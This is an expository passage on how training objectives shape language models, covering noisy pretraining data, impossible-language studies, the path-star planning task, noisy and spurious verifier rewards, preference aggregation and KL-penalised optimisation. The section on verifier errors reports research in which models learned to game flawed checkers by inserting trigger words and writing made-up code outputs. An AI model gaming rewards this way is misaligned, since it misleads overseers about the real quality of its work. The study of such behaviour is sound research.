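Alajrami and Aletras used random numbers as targets. When answers are unrelated to the question in this way, a model can learn only how often each answer occurs, unless it sees the same examples repeatedly and memorises them. Krestnikov cites two findings on this subject from 2017. Zhang and colleagues found that neural networks can memorise random labels, and Rolnick and colleagues found that they tolerate massive label noise.

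The two findings are compatible. Suppose a classifier has ten categories, and someone replaces 80% of the training labels with categories drawn at random. The correct category then has a probability of 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 and each of the others 0.08. The best prediction is much less confident than before, but its top choice is still correct. If all the labels are random, memorising them lowers a network's loss on the training examples but does not help it classify new ones. Noise thus makes a task harder to learn, but the task becomes unlearnable only when no connection between input and label remains.

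Random text in a pretraining collection is a milder problem, because it comes with its own contexts. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained GPT-2-sized models (124 million parameters) on web text to which they had added 1%, 5% or 20% random tokens. Such text gets into real collections through decoding errors and abandoned websites. With 5% noise, the loss on clean text was 0.2% higher than without noise, and with 20% it was about 1% higher. Part of this increase arose because the models trained on noisy data received less clean text in the same number of training steps. The gap shrank when the researchers compared models after the same amount of clean training.

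The mixture formula explains why the effect is so small. A passage of ordinary English almost never occurs in random text, so P(noise | z) is practically zero for an ordinary context z, and the best prediction there is the same as without the noise. Ru and colleagues assume this separation between ordinary text and noise in their proof. It does not hold for noisy labels, because they attach wrong targets to ordinary inputs.

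The noise remained almost impossible to learn, and the model's loss on it fell very slowly. If all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens were equally likely, the lowest possible loss on random text would be about 10.8. Predictions on clean text get worse because the model uses capacity and training steps on the noise.

Ru and colleagues warn that noise may still harm a model in later use, but their evidence is thin. They trained simple classifiers on the outputs of the finished models and tested them on four datasets. Average accuracy with a linear classifier was 71.2% for the clean model and between 71.1% and 71.3% for the three noisy ones. It dropped to 69.8% only for a model whose noise came from a narrow range of tokens, and this drop disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier.

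### Shuffled sentences and "impossible" languages

Shuffling the words within each sentence damages text in a more targeted way, since the words stay the same. It makes something unlearnable only if the shuffle is random. The earlier corpus had two equally common sentences, "The zookeeper fed the panda bamboo" and "The zookeeper fed the lion meat", and an entropy of 0.69 per sentence. If a program puts the six words in a new random order each time, each sentence has 720 equally likely versions, and the entropy rises to ln 1,440, or 7.27. No model can remove the additional 6.58, because the word order no longer follows any rule. A model can still learn that "panda" and "bamboo" occur together.

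If the program instead applies the same rearrangement every time, there are still only two possible sentences, and the entropy stays at 0.69. The same is true of any rearrangement that can be undone, such as writing every sentence backwards. The best possible model does equally well on the original and rearranged text, so any difference between real models must come from how quickly they learn or what their architecture can represent.

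This distinction helps make sense of a dispute among linguists. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models reveal little about human language because they learn impossible languages, which no human could acquire, as easily as real ones. Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this claim by training GPT-2 models on English and many altered versions of it. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, illustrate the method with the sentence "He packs his very heavy suit case." One fixed shuffle turns it into "packs He heavy suit case very. his" and reorders "They pack his very heavy suit case" the same way.

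Kallini and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. Models trained on randomly shuffled sentences had the highest perplexity, followed by those trained on fixed shuffles and then on shuffles within a small window of words. Reversed sentences came much closer to normal ones. In the last group of languages, a grammatical marker appeared a fixed number of words after the verb instead of directly beside it. The differences in perplexity were minimal in this group, although normal placement did best.

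The high perplexity for random shuffles was unavoidable, so it is not evidence of a model's preferences. The results for fixed shuffles are more informative, since the models could in principle have done as well on them as on English. A shuffle that depends on the length of a sentence requires a model to learn a separate word order for every length, which plausibly takes more data. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes a similar objection to the whole approach, arguing that the languages that are hard to learn are simply more complex or more random. Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, argues that a confound undermines the study's most important comparison.

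The ranking was also hard to reproduce in other languages. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) extended the experiment to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. In most cases GPT-2 learned a language and its altered version about equally easily, and sometimes it did better on the altered one. Perplexity differed much more between languages such as Finnish and Italian than between Italian and altered Italian. The paper builds on earlier studies that trained models on shuffled or reversed text, including Mitchell and Bowers (2020) and Sinha and colleagues (2021).

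All the shuffles in this study were fixed, and a reader could also undo its other changes, so the lowest possible loss was about the same for each pair. The small differences are therefore what one would expect if GPT-2 has little built-in preference for human word order. Other studies are divided. *Anything Goes?* (2025) also found no clear separation between real and impossible languages across several languages, but it did find some biases resembling those of human learners. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports new experiments with results that agree with those of Kallini and colleagues. Nothing in the objective prevents models from learning a fixed but unnatural order, so the disagreement is about how much more slowly they learn it.

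### Copying when the causal mask is missing

A training program usually feeds a whole passage into the network at once, so without the causal mask the network just has to copy the token one place to the right. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and the copied token's score is 20 higher than all the others. The loss is then

ln(1 + 50,256 e⁻²⁰) ≈ 0.0001

which is far below the entropy of any natural text. A developer who sees such a loss should suspect a leak.

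A model that can see the whole passage during training learns to copy the next token, and so it cannot write text. Text generation uses the prediction at the last position, where there is no token to the right to copy. That position had no target during training, and copying was enough at every other position, so the model did not need to learn to use the preceding words. It still minimised the loss correctly, because the next token has a probability of 1 given the whole passage.

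Some programs also include the token just after the passage as a target. That token is not in the network's input, so training teaches some real prediction, but a passage of 1,024 tokens provides one useful target instead of 1,024.

### A partial leak in the path-star task

Teacher forcing can leak part of an answer even when the mask works properly. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a small puzzle, the path-star task, to demonstrate this. A graph has several arms that start at the same central node. The model receives a list of all the connections in random order, the central node, and the last node of one arm. It must then write out that arm from the centre to the end.

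*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives an example with the arms 4–8–2–7, 4–5–10–6 and 4–9–1–3. If the goal is node 7, the answer is "4 8 2 7". The centre, node 4, is given, so the model has to predict the other three nodes.

| Earlier nodes of the answer | Target | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Tracing the arm back from 7 to 2 and from 2 to 8 |
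| 4 8 | 2 | Finding the connection that starts at 8 |
| 4 8 2 | 7 | Finding the connection that starts at 2 |

Only the first choice requires planning. For every later node, teacher forcing supplies the correct previous node, so the model can look up the connection without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

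They argue that the model learns this easy lookup early on. The loss on the later nodes and its gradient then approach zero, so the model can learn further only from the first node. To predict that node, it must combine several backward steps, and a partly correct combination is no better than a guess. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, only one of 100,000 combinations would lower the loss. The model therefore never learns to trace an arm backwards. Instead, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end.

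Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. All three could fit 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape their accuracy was about one divided by the number of arms, the rate expected from guessing. On the same task, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues measured 50% accuracy with two arms, 20% with five and 5% with twenty (*Looking beyond the next token*, 2025). A network that memorises random labels also fits its training data perfectly and can only guess on new examples, and these models treated the first node like a random label even though it is not random.

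Two further tests support the lookup explanation. When the researchers placed a model on a randomly chosen arm, it nearly always followed that arm to its end, whatever the goal. When they trained models to write the answer backwards, from the goal to the centre, even models trained from scratch solved the task, because each node then requires only one lookup.

The failure on the path-star task is different from the accumulation of small errors that people often complain about when a model writes. A model with a 1% error rate per token makes at least one mistake in 200 tokens about 87% of the time, but it has still learned to predict each token well. In the path-star task, the model fails at its first real prediction. The graph and the goal fully determine the answer, so a model that minimized the objective would get it right, but training does not reach that minimum.

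### Is teacher forcing to blame?

Frydenlund confirmed the failure in 2024 but questioned the diagnosis. He trained models to predict only the first node of the arm, so that there were no later nodes to look up. They still failed in all 11 runs for each number of arms from two to five. The lookup therefore does not itself prevent learning. Bachmann and Nagarajan ran the same test for the final version of their paper and argued that the lookup does harm by using up the targets that could have taught the model to trace an arm. Their explanation leaves open why the goal alone is not enough to teach it.

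The results depended heavily on how the graph was written. When Frydenlund kept each arm's connections together and stated the goal before the graph, all runs succeeded. When the goal came after the graph, so that a network with a causal mask had to process the graph without access to the goal, all runs still succeeded with two arms, but only 36% did with three and 9% with four or five. These successes are a weak counterexample, because when an arm's connections are kept together, its first node is always the same distance before the goal and the model can find it by position. When the connections were shuffled, every run failed, whether the goal came before or after the graph.

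Frydenlund also proved that a transformer with a causal mask can represent a solution to the shuffled version, but in his experiments only a network without the mask found one consistently. That network learned to restore hidden nodes of the answer, and each training batch included the same graph with different goals.

In 2025 he got ordinary left-to-right models to solve the shuffled task. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, describes several changes that work on small graphs:

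- hiding some of the earlier nodes in the answer, or replacing them with random ones
- choosing any node on the arm as the goal, and not always the last
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the arm above the others, and nearer ones above farther ones

Replacing nodes resembles scheduled sampling, but it does not change the objective's minimum here, since the graph and the goal determine every node of the answer. According to Frydenlund, all these changes work because they give the model easier versions of the full problem. In the example, finding the first node takes one backward step if the goal is node 2 and two if the goal is node 7. Once a model can do the short version, it has only one more step to learn. Several of the changes leave the lookup available, so the model can learn the task without being prevented from using it.

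None of the methods worked well with more or longer arms. Frydenlund also asked models to list the first and last node of every arm before answering. Listing them involves no choice, yet only 4 of 80 runs learned the task, which suggests that choosing an arm is not the difficult part. He concludes that next-token prediction is sufficient for the puzzle and that the original version is an unusually unhelpful way to teach it. Bachmann and Nagarajan had suggested that the same problem might lead models to write stories with arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings. Neither they nor Frydenlund tested this, and Frydenlund doubts that the problem applies to ordinary text.

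The choice of which tokens count in the loss also affects how readily a model learns a task. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) found that next-token models learn a lookahead planning task more readily when they also have to predict the text of the graph, although its connections are random. These models still needed far more examples than masked diffusion models, and the gap widened as the graphs grew. The diffusion models filled in the answer from the goal backwards without instruction. When both kinds of model had to give the answer in reverse, they needed about the same number of examples.

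### Showing later nodes early

Thankaraj and colleagues kept the next-token loss and the architecture but changed the training text. In some training examples, they inserted a few later nodes of the answer, between special markers, before the first choice. For the example above, the text might read "4 (2) 8 2 7", with brackets in place of the markers. The model now has to predict 2 before it has seen 8, so it cannot use the forward lookup. It can find 2 with one backward step from the goal, and then 8 with another from 2.

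The inserted nodes never included the goal or the first node of the arm, which would have given away the answer. The other training examples were unchanged, so the model also learned to answer without inserted nodes. The table gives the percentage of new graphs that models solved when the inserted stretch varied at random. In the last column, the model wrote its own later nodes between the markers before it wrote the answer.

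| Graph | Ordinary training | Later nodes in training, direct answer | Later nodes in training and in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, length 5 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 arms, length 5 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 arms, length 5 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 arms, length 10 | 50 | 50 | 91 |

The models solved every graph with shorter arms even without writing the later nodes first, so training on the altered text had taught them to trace an arm internally. When the arms had length 10, they still guessed unless they wrote an intermediate step. Multi-token prediction can have a similar effect, because the model must predict a later node without seeing the one before it. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), a two-layer network trained to predict two nodes at once learned to reason backwards from the goal.

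Thankaraj and colleagues knew which choice was hard and used this to decide where to insert the nodes. The hard choices are rarely obvious in ordinary text, although they suggest that random positions could also work. They also tested the method on a less artificial task, in which a model writes out the steps of an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable nodes in a graph. In the hardest version, accuracy rose from 27% to 48%.

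## How wrong can a reward be before training fails?

If half the worked solutions in a text collection are wrong, next-token prediction teaches a model to write wrong solutions about half the time. Training on rewards tolerates errors better, as long as they are random. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is always right then earns an average reward of 0.9, and a model that is always wrong earns 0.2. The errors narrow the gap, but right answers still earn more on average. If the verifier always accepts certain wrong answers, however, a model can learn to produce those.

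### Marking answers in groups

Developers often train against a verifier with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made popular. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break each round of it into four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, for example eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a mark, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
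3. The program subtracts the group's mean mark from each mark and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how far the marks spread. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The mean mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every mark equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

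Training on a problem that the model never solves therefore doesn't help the model solve it, however often the problem appears. Rare successes help little, because if the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 99.2% of its groups of eight contain no right answer. Rad and colleagues calculate that, with a perfect verifier, accuracy on a problem rises fastest when the model solves it half the time. At a success rate of 10%, accuracy rises about a fifth as fast, and at 1%, less than a hundredth as fast.

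Practice on other problems can still help, because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* after giving half the training problems a wrong answer key. Early in training, the model's accuracy on those problems rose about as fast as on the others.

### Why the sign of J matters

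Let a be the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers, b the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, and s the share of the model's answers that are right. The average mark is

m = s a + (1 − s) b

Right answers get a on average, so they differ from the mean by

a − m = (1 − s)(a − b)

and wrong answers differ from it by

b − m = −s (a − b)

The gap between the two is a − b, whatever the value of s. Statisticians call this gap Youden's index, or J. For the verifier in the opening example, J is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If a quarter of the model's answers are right, the average mark is 0.375, so right answers score 0.525 above that on average and wrong ones 0.175 below it.

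Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the gap but not its sign. In a large group, the advantage of right answers over wrong ones is 1.45 with this verifier and 2.31 with a perfect one. For the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, Rad and colleagues derive the speed at which the share of wrong answers, w, changes:

dw/dt = −η (J / σ) w² (1 − w)²

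Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Every other factor is positive, so wrong answers become rarer if J is positive and more common if J is negative. If J is zero, the model drifts without any tendency to improve.

According to this equation, random errors slow training but don't change the final accuracy. With a J of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier. If training includes a KL penalty, however, random errors do change the final result, because the strength of the reward relative to the penalty is proportional to J. A noisier verifier therefore leaves the model closer to where it started.

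### Random errors in code generation

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, without a KL penalty on about 10,000 Python problems. They marked each program by running unit tests, then changed some of the marks at random. The table gives the percentage of new problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

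| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The runs ended after 1,410 steps with the accuracies still far apart, so they were too short to show whether training with a noisy verifier eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect one.

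The two verifiers with a J of 0.3 produced different results, and the standard deviation of the marks may explain why. When only 13% of programs are right, a verifier that rejects most of them gives very few marks of 1. The standard deviation is then small, and dividing by it enlarges the advantage of a right program. A verifier that accepts 70% of wrong programs produces a larger standard deviation and a smaller advantage. Once nearly all programs are right, the equation predicts the reverse, so the ranking of the two verifiers could change in a longer run.

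The collapse in the last row is much larger than the equation predicts. A J of −0.1 should change the model at most about a third as fast as a J of 0.3, yet it lowered accuracy by 12.6 points, while a J of 0.3 raised it by only two or three. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, which ran past the length limit and scored 0 even if they would have been right. This would have lowered J further during training.

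### When random errors do more damage

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, but it also found large differences between models. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), reversing the marks on 40% of questions had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all marks were correct. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

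Reversing a share f of the marks gives J = 1 − 2f, which is 0.2 for the Qwen run and 0.4 for the Llama run. J describes only the marks, and the outcome also depends on what the model can already do and how stable its training is. If J alone determined the outcome, Llama should have learned faster. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used one from the Qwen family, so the literature may make training on faulty rewards look safer than it is.

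The harm from reward errors also depends on the training set-up. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty, and random errors lowered their models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. They also left out clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

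The errors real verifiers make are usually systematic. For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" every time the answer key has "1/2". In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built several such errors into an otherwise perfect verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with each version of the verifier. The table gives the models' accuracy on new sums.

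| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
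| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

At the start of training, an ordinary attempt at a sum was rewarded about one time in five, while an answer containing the chosen word was always rewarded. Both models learned to include the word. When it was "Certainly", they put it at the beginning and otherwise worked through the sum as before. Once every answer contained the word, every answer got the same reward, so the models could learn nothing more from comparing the answers in a group, and accuracy levelled off.

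With "python", the models learned to write the word and also began to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output, because they could not run the code. The verifier rewarded these answers, so training made this behaviour more common and careful arithmetic rarer.

Egashira and colleagues found that whether a rewarded phrase does this much harm depends largely on how often it appears at the start of training and whether answers containing it tend to be right. The three-word phrase "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers, which were worse than average, and rewarding it reduced final accuracy to 2%. "To the result" was about as common, but the answers containing it were better than average, and rewarding it led to a final accuracy of 68%. Answers containing "Let me verify" were also worse than average, but only 5.9% of the initial answers included it. When it was rewarded,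 the model still stopped using the phrase and reached 89% accuracy.

J measured before training does not predict such a collapse. If 5% of wrong answers contain the rewarded word when training starts, J is 0.95, far better than the 0.5 of a verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers at random. J falls to 0 once every answer contains the word. J can also rise during training when a verifier rejects right answers. One such verifier rejected everything written in English, so J was close to zero at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, the verifier's errors stopped, and Qwen's accuracy then improved.

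Reducing a verifier's errors can make the trained model less accurate. The verifier that accepted near misses accepted them both above and below the correct answer. When Egashira and colleagues limited this to one side, the verifier made fewer errors at first, but the models, especially OLMo, ended up less accurate. The new rule may have taught them to guess consistently too high or too low.

This result comes from one artificial task with errors the researchers designed, although a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests that the distinction also holds for natural errors. In one study, incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the training reward but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, apparently because the model did not learn to exploit the gaps. Language models used as judges, however, have weaknesses that a model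 in training can learn to exploit.

Using a perfect verifier occasionally can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step, accuracy no longer levelled off early in the milder cases. To prevent the collapse in the "python" case, they had to use it at every second step. The models usually kept producing the rewarded pattern, but combined it with correct reasoning.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

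Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gain from random rewards is unexpected because J is zero when a coin toss determines every mark, so training should not improve a model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

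*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping and the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a code-like style, which tends to give it right answers. Under random rewards, increases and decreases in a token's probability should cancel out over time, but clipping can prevent this. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.02 can rise to 0.024 or fall to 0.016 before clipping stops the change. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the lower limit is 0.72, but the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore restrains decreases in the probability of common tokens more than increases, and could strengthen whatever the model already does most.

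*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. As Gupta and Joshi summarise it, the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, and models outside the Qwen family can also gain from random rewards. The paper argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

Memorised test questions could account for part of the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning, which would explain why the gains largely disappeared on a newer test. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also reports gains from random rewards on some logic tasks, and concludes that how well a model already fits a task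 matters more than contamination alone.

The strongest evidence that the model already had the ability comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which removed the maths problems as well as accurate grading. An early version of OLMo-2 was told to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning, but was given a string of random tokens in place of the problem. Coin tosses determined the rewards. After 500 steps, the model's accuracy on real problems had risen from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens without the instruction produced a very different result.

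Training must have made the model use an ability it already had, since it cannot have learned mathematics from problems that did not exist. Perhaps it became more likely to reason step by step or to give its answer in the expected form. The theory of J does not rule this out, because it concerns only whether the marks favour right answers. Random marks still change a model, and they can raise its score if it has useful habits that it applies too rarely. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that a reward is good, unless the developer has also trained with a random one for comparison.

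### Wrong labels that were right

*Spurious Rewards* also reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did nearly as well when trained with wrong answer keys as with correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of the supposedly wrong keys and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in another form. After a larger check with GPT-5 Pro and other tools, they removed 16.4% of the dataset.

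The model trained only on the remaining wrong keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys. It did about as well as a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box, so it apparently learned nothing from the keys beyond the answer format. It still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had several.

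These results seriously weaken the claim that wrong answer keys are almost as good as correct ones, but they do not refute the finding about random rewards. Zhu and Kang trained a model on random answer keys, and it ended up less accurate than before training. But a random key differs from a random reward, because nearly every answer gets a 0 when the key is a random number, while a coin toss gives many answers a 1.

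A wrong answer key does the most harm when the model is likely to produce the answer it contains. Yang and colleagues point out that if the model never gives that answer, every answer in the group is marked 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model sometimes gives it, training makes the error more common. Keys that the model never matches still waste training problems. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of such keys from 10% to 50%, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on six mathematics tests fell from 44.5% to 36.1%.

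*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used each model's most common wrong answer as the answer key, which should be especially harmful. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the keys were wrong, while Llama models tended to earn high rewards without improving. The researchers relied on a verifier to identify wrong answers, and it could have rejected some correct ones, as happened in the data that Zhu and Kang checked.

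### Raters who disagree

Raters may disagree about which answer is better without either side being mistaken. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a business plan, and raters compare a blunt answer, a gentle one and an evasive one. Sixty per cent care most about useful criticism and rank the answers blunt, gentle, evasive. The other 40% care most about kindness and rank them gentle, evasive, blunt. The data record which answer each rater preferred, but not why.

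Developers usually train a reward model on such comparisons. It gives each answer a score u, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(u_B − u_A))

Training lowers the cross-entropy of these predictions. As in next-token training, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the actual outcome. At the minimum, these differences sum to zero for each answer, so its total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. If every pair appears equally often, the answer with the most wins gets the highest score. Ranking answers by total wins is called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference training ranks answers this way when the reasons for disagreement are hidden.

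| Answer | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to gentle | Preferred to evasive | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| Evasive | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | 0 |

Only differences between scores matter, so the table sets the lowest score to 0. The gentle answer gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the blunt one to both alternatives. The reward model predicts that 58% of raters would choose gentle over blunt, but only 40% would. If the developers had left the evasive answer, which hardly anyone wants, out of the comparisons, the blunt answer would have scored 0.41 higher than the gentle one.

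The gentle answer may be a reasonable compromise here, since nobody ranks it last. But comparisons do not record how strongly people feel, so a rater who finds an answer slightly too brief counts as much against it as one who finds it dangerous. Adding more raters with the same mix of views would not change the result, because the reward model has no information about what separates the two groups.

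Siththaranjan and colleagues studied real preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which some raters had judged answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range can be a sign that raters disagree about an answer, and a developer can then favour answers that few people would rate very badly.

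## How does training on rewards change what a model says?

Next-token prediction and training on rewards penalise opposite mistakes. In next-token prediction, the loss is very high when a text continues in a way the model gave almost no probability. In training on rewards, a bad answer lowers the model's average reward, but a good answer that the model never writes has no effect. These penalties correspond to the two directions of KL divergence. Reward training makes answers less varied. This is due more to the rewards and to what the model tended to write beforehand than to the direction of KL divergence, which also matters and which many researchers use to explain the effect.

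### Two directions of KL divergence

Let r be a target distribution and p the model's distribution. Forward KL, D(r ‖ p), averages over outcomes drawn from the target. Cross-entropy training minimises forward KL, with the training text as the target. Reverse KL, D(p ‖ r), averages over the model's own outputs.

*TMPO* (2026), a paper on reward training for diffusion models, compares how forward and reverse KL penalize a model for leaving out an outcome. If the outcome has probability r under the target and p under the model, it contributes r ln(r/p) to forward KL, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. It contributes p ln(p/r) to reverse KL, which is zero when p is zero. *TMPO* slightly exaggerates when it infers that a model can collapse onto a single peak of the target without penalty under reverse KL. In Huszár's example, where half the data were "aa" and half "bb", a model that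 always wrote "aa" had a reverse KL of ln 2, or 0.69, and an infinite forward KL.

The difference is easiest to see when the model cannot match the target. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) uses a target with two equal bell curves and a model with only one. Suppose the target's curves are centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares a broad model curve centred between the two peaks with a narrow one centred on the right-hand peak.

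| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Centre 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |

Forward KL favours the broad curve, which covers both peaks but is highest at 0, where its density is about 28 times that of the target. A model fitted this way often produces outcomes that hardly ever occur in the data. Reverse KL favours the narrow curve, which produces only realistic outcomes but omits half of them.

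As in Huszár's example, the contrast between the two divergences disappears if the model is flexible enough. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, repeated the experiment with a model that has a separate probability for each outcome, and it reproduced both peaks under either divergence. A large language model is closer to this flexible case. If it still loses variety in reward training, the distribution it is moving towards may itself lack variety.

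### The optimum under a reward and a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a model trained only to maximise a reward does best by giving all its probability to the answer with the highest reward. If several answers tie for the highest reward, any division of the probability among them is equally good. A better reward or a more thorough search for good answers would not fix this narrowness, since even a perfect reward has this kind of optimum. Korbak and colleagues cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which reward training made text less fluent and less varied.

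Developers therefore often add a KL penalty. If R(x) is the reward for answer x and p₀(x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, training maximises

J = Σ p(x) R(x) − β Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / p₀(x)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best p, define a new distribution

p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(x) = β ln [p*(x) / p₀(x)] + β ln Z. Substituting this for R(x) in J makes the terms with p₀ cancel and leaves

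J = β ln Z − β D(p ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on the model, and the divergence is zero only if p equals p*. The best model is therefore p*, in which each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(R/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The equation also shows that training with this penalty minimises a reverse KL divergence with p* as its target.

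Z cancels when one compares two answers a and b:

p*(a) / p*(b) = [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] · exp([R(a) − R(b)] / β)

With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. If the rewards are equal, the odds don't change. The table applies the formula to three answers. A and B each earn a reward of 0.8, and C earns 1.0.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
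| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Optimum, β = 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Optimum, β = 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

As the penalty weakens, C becomes the most probable, although its reward is only slightly higher. A and C are equally probable when β is 0.2 / ln 6, or about 0.11. A remains twice as probable as B at every penalty strength because they earn the same reward.

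### Mode collapse

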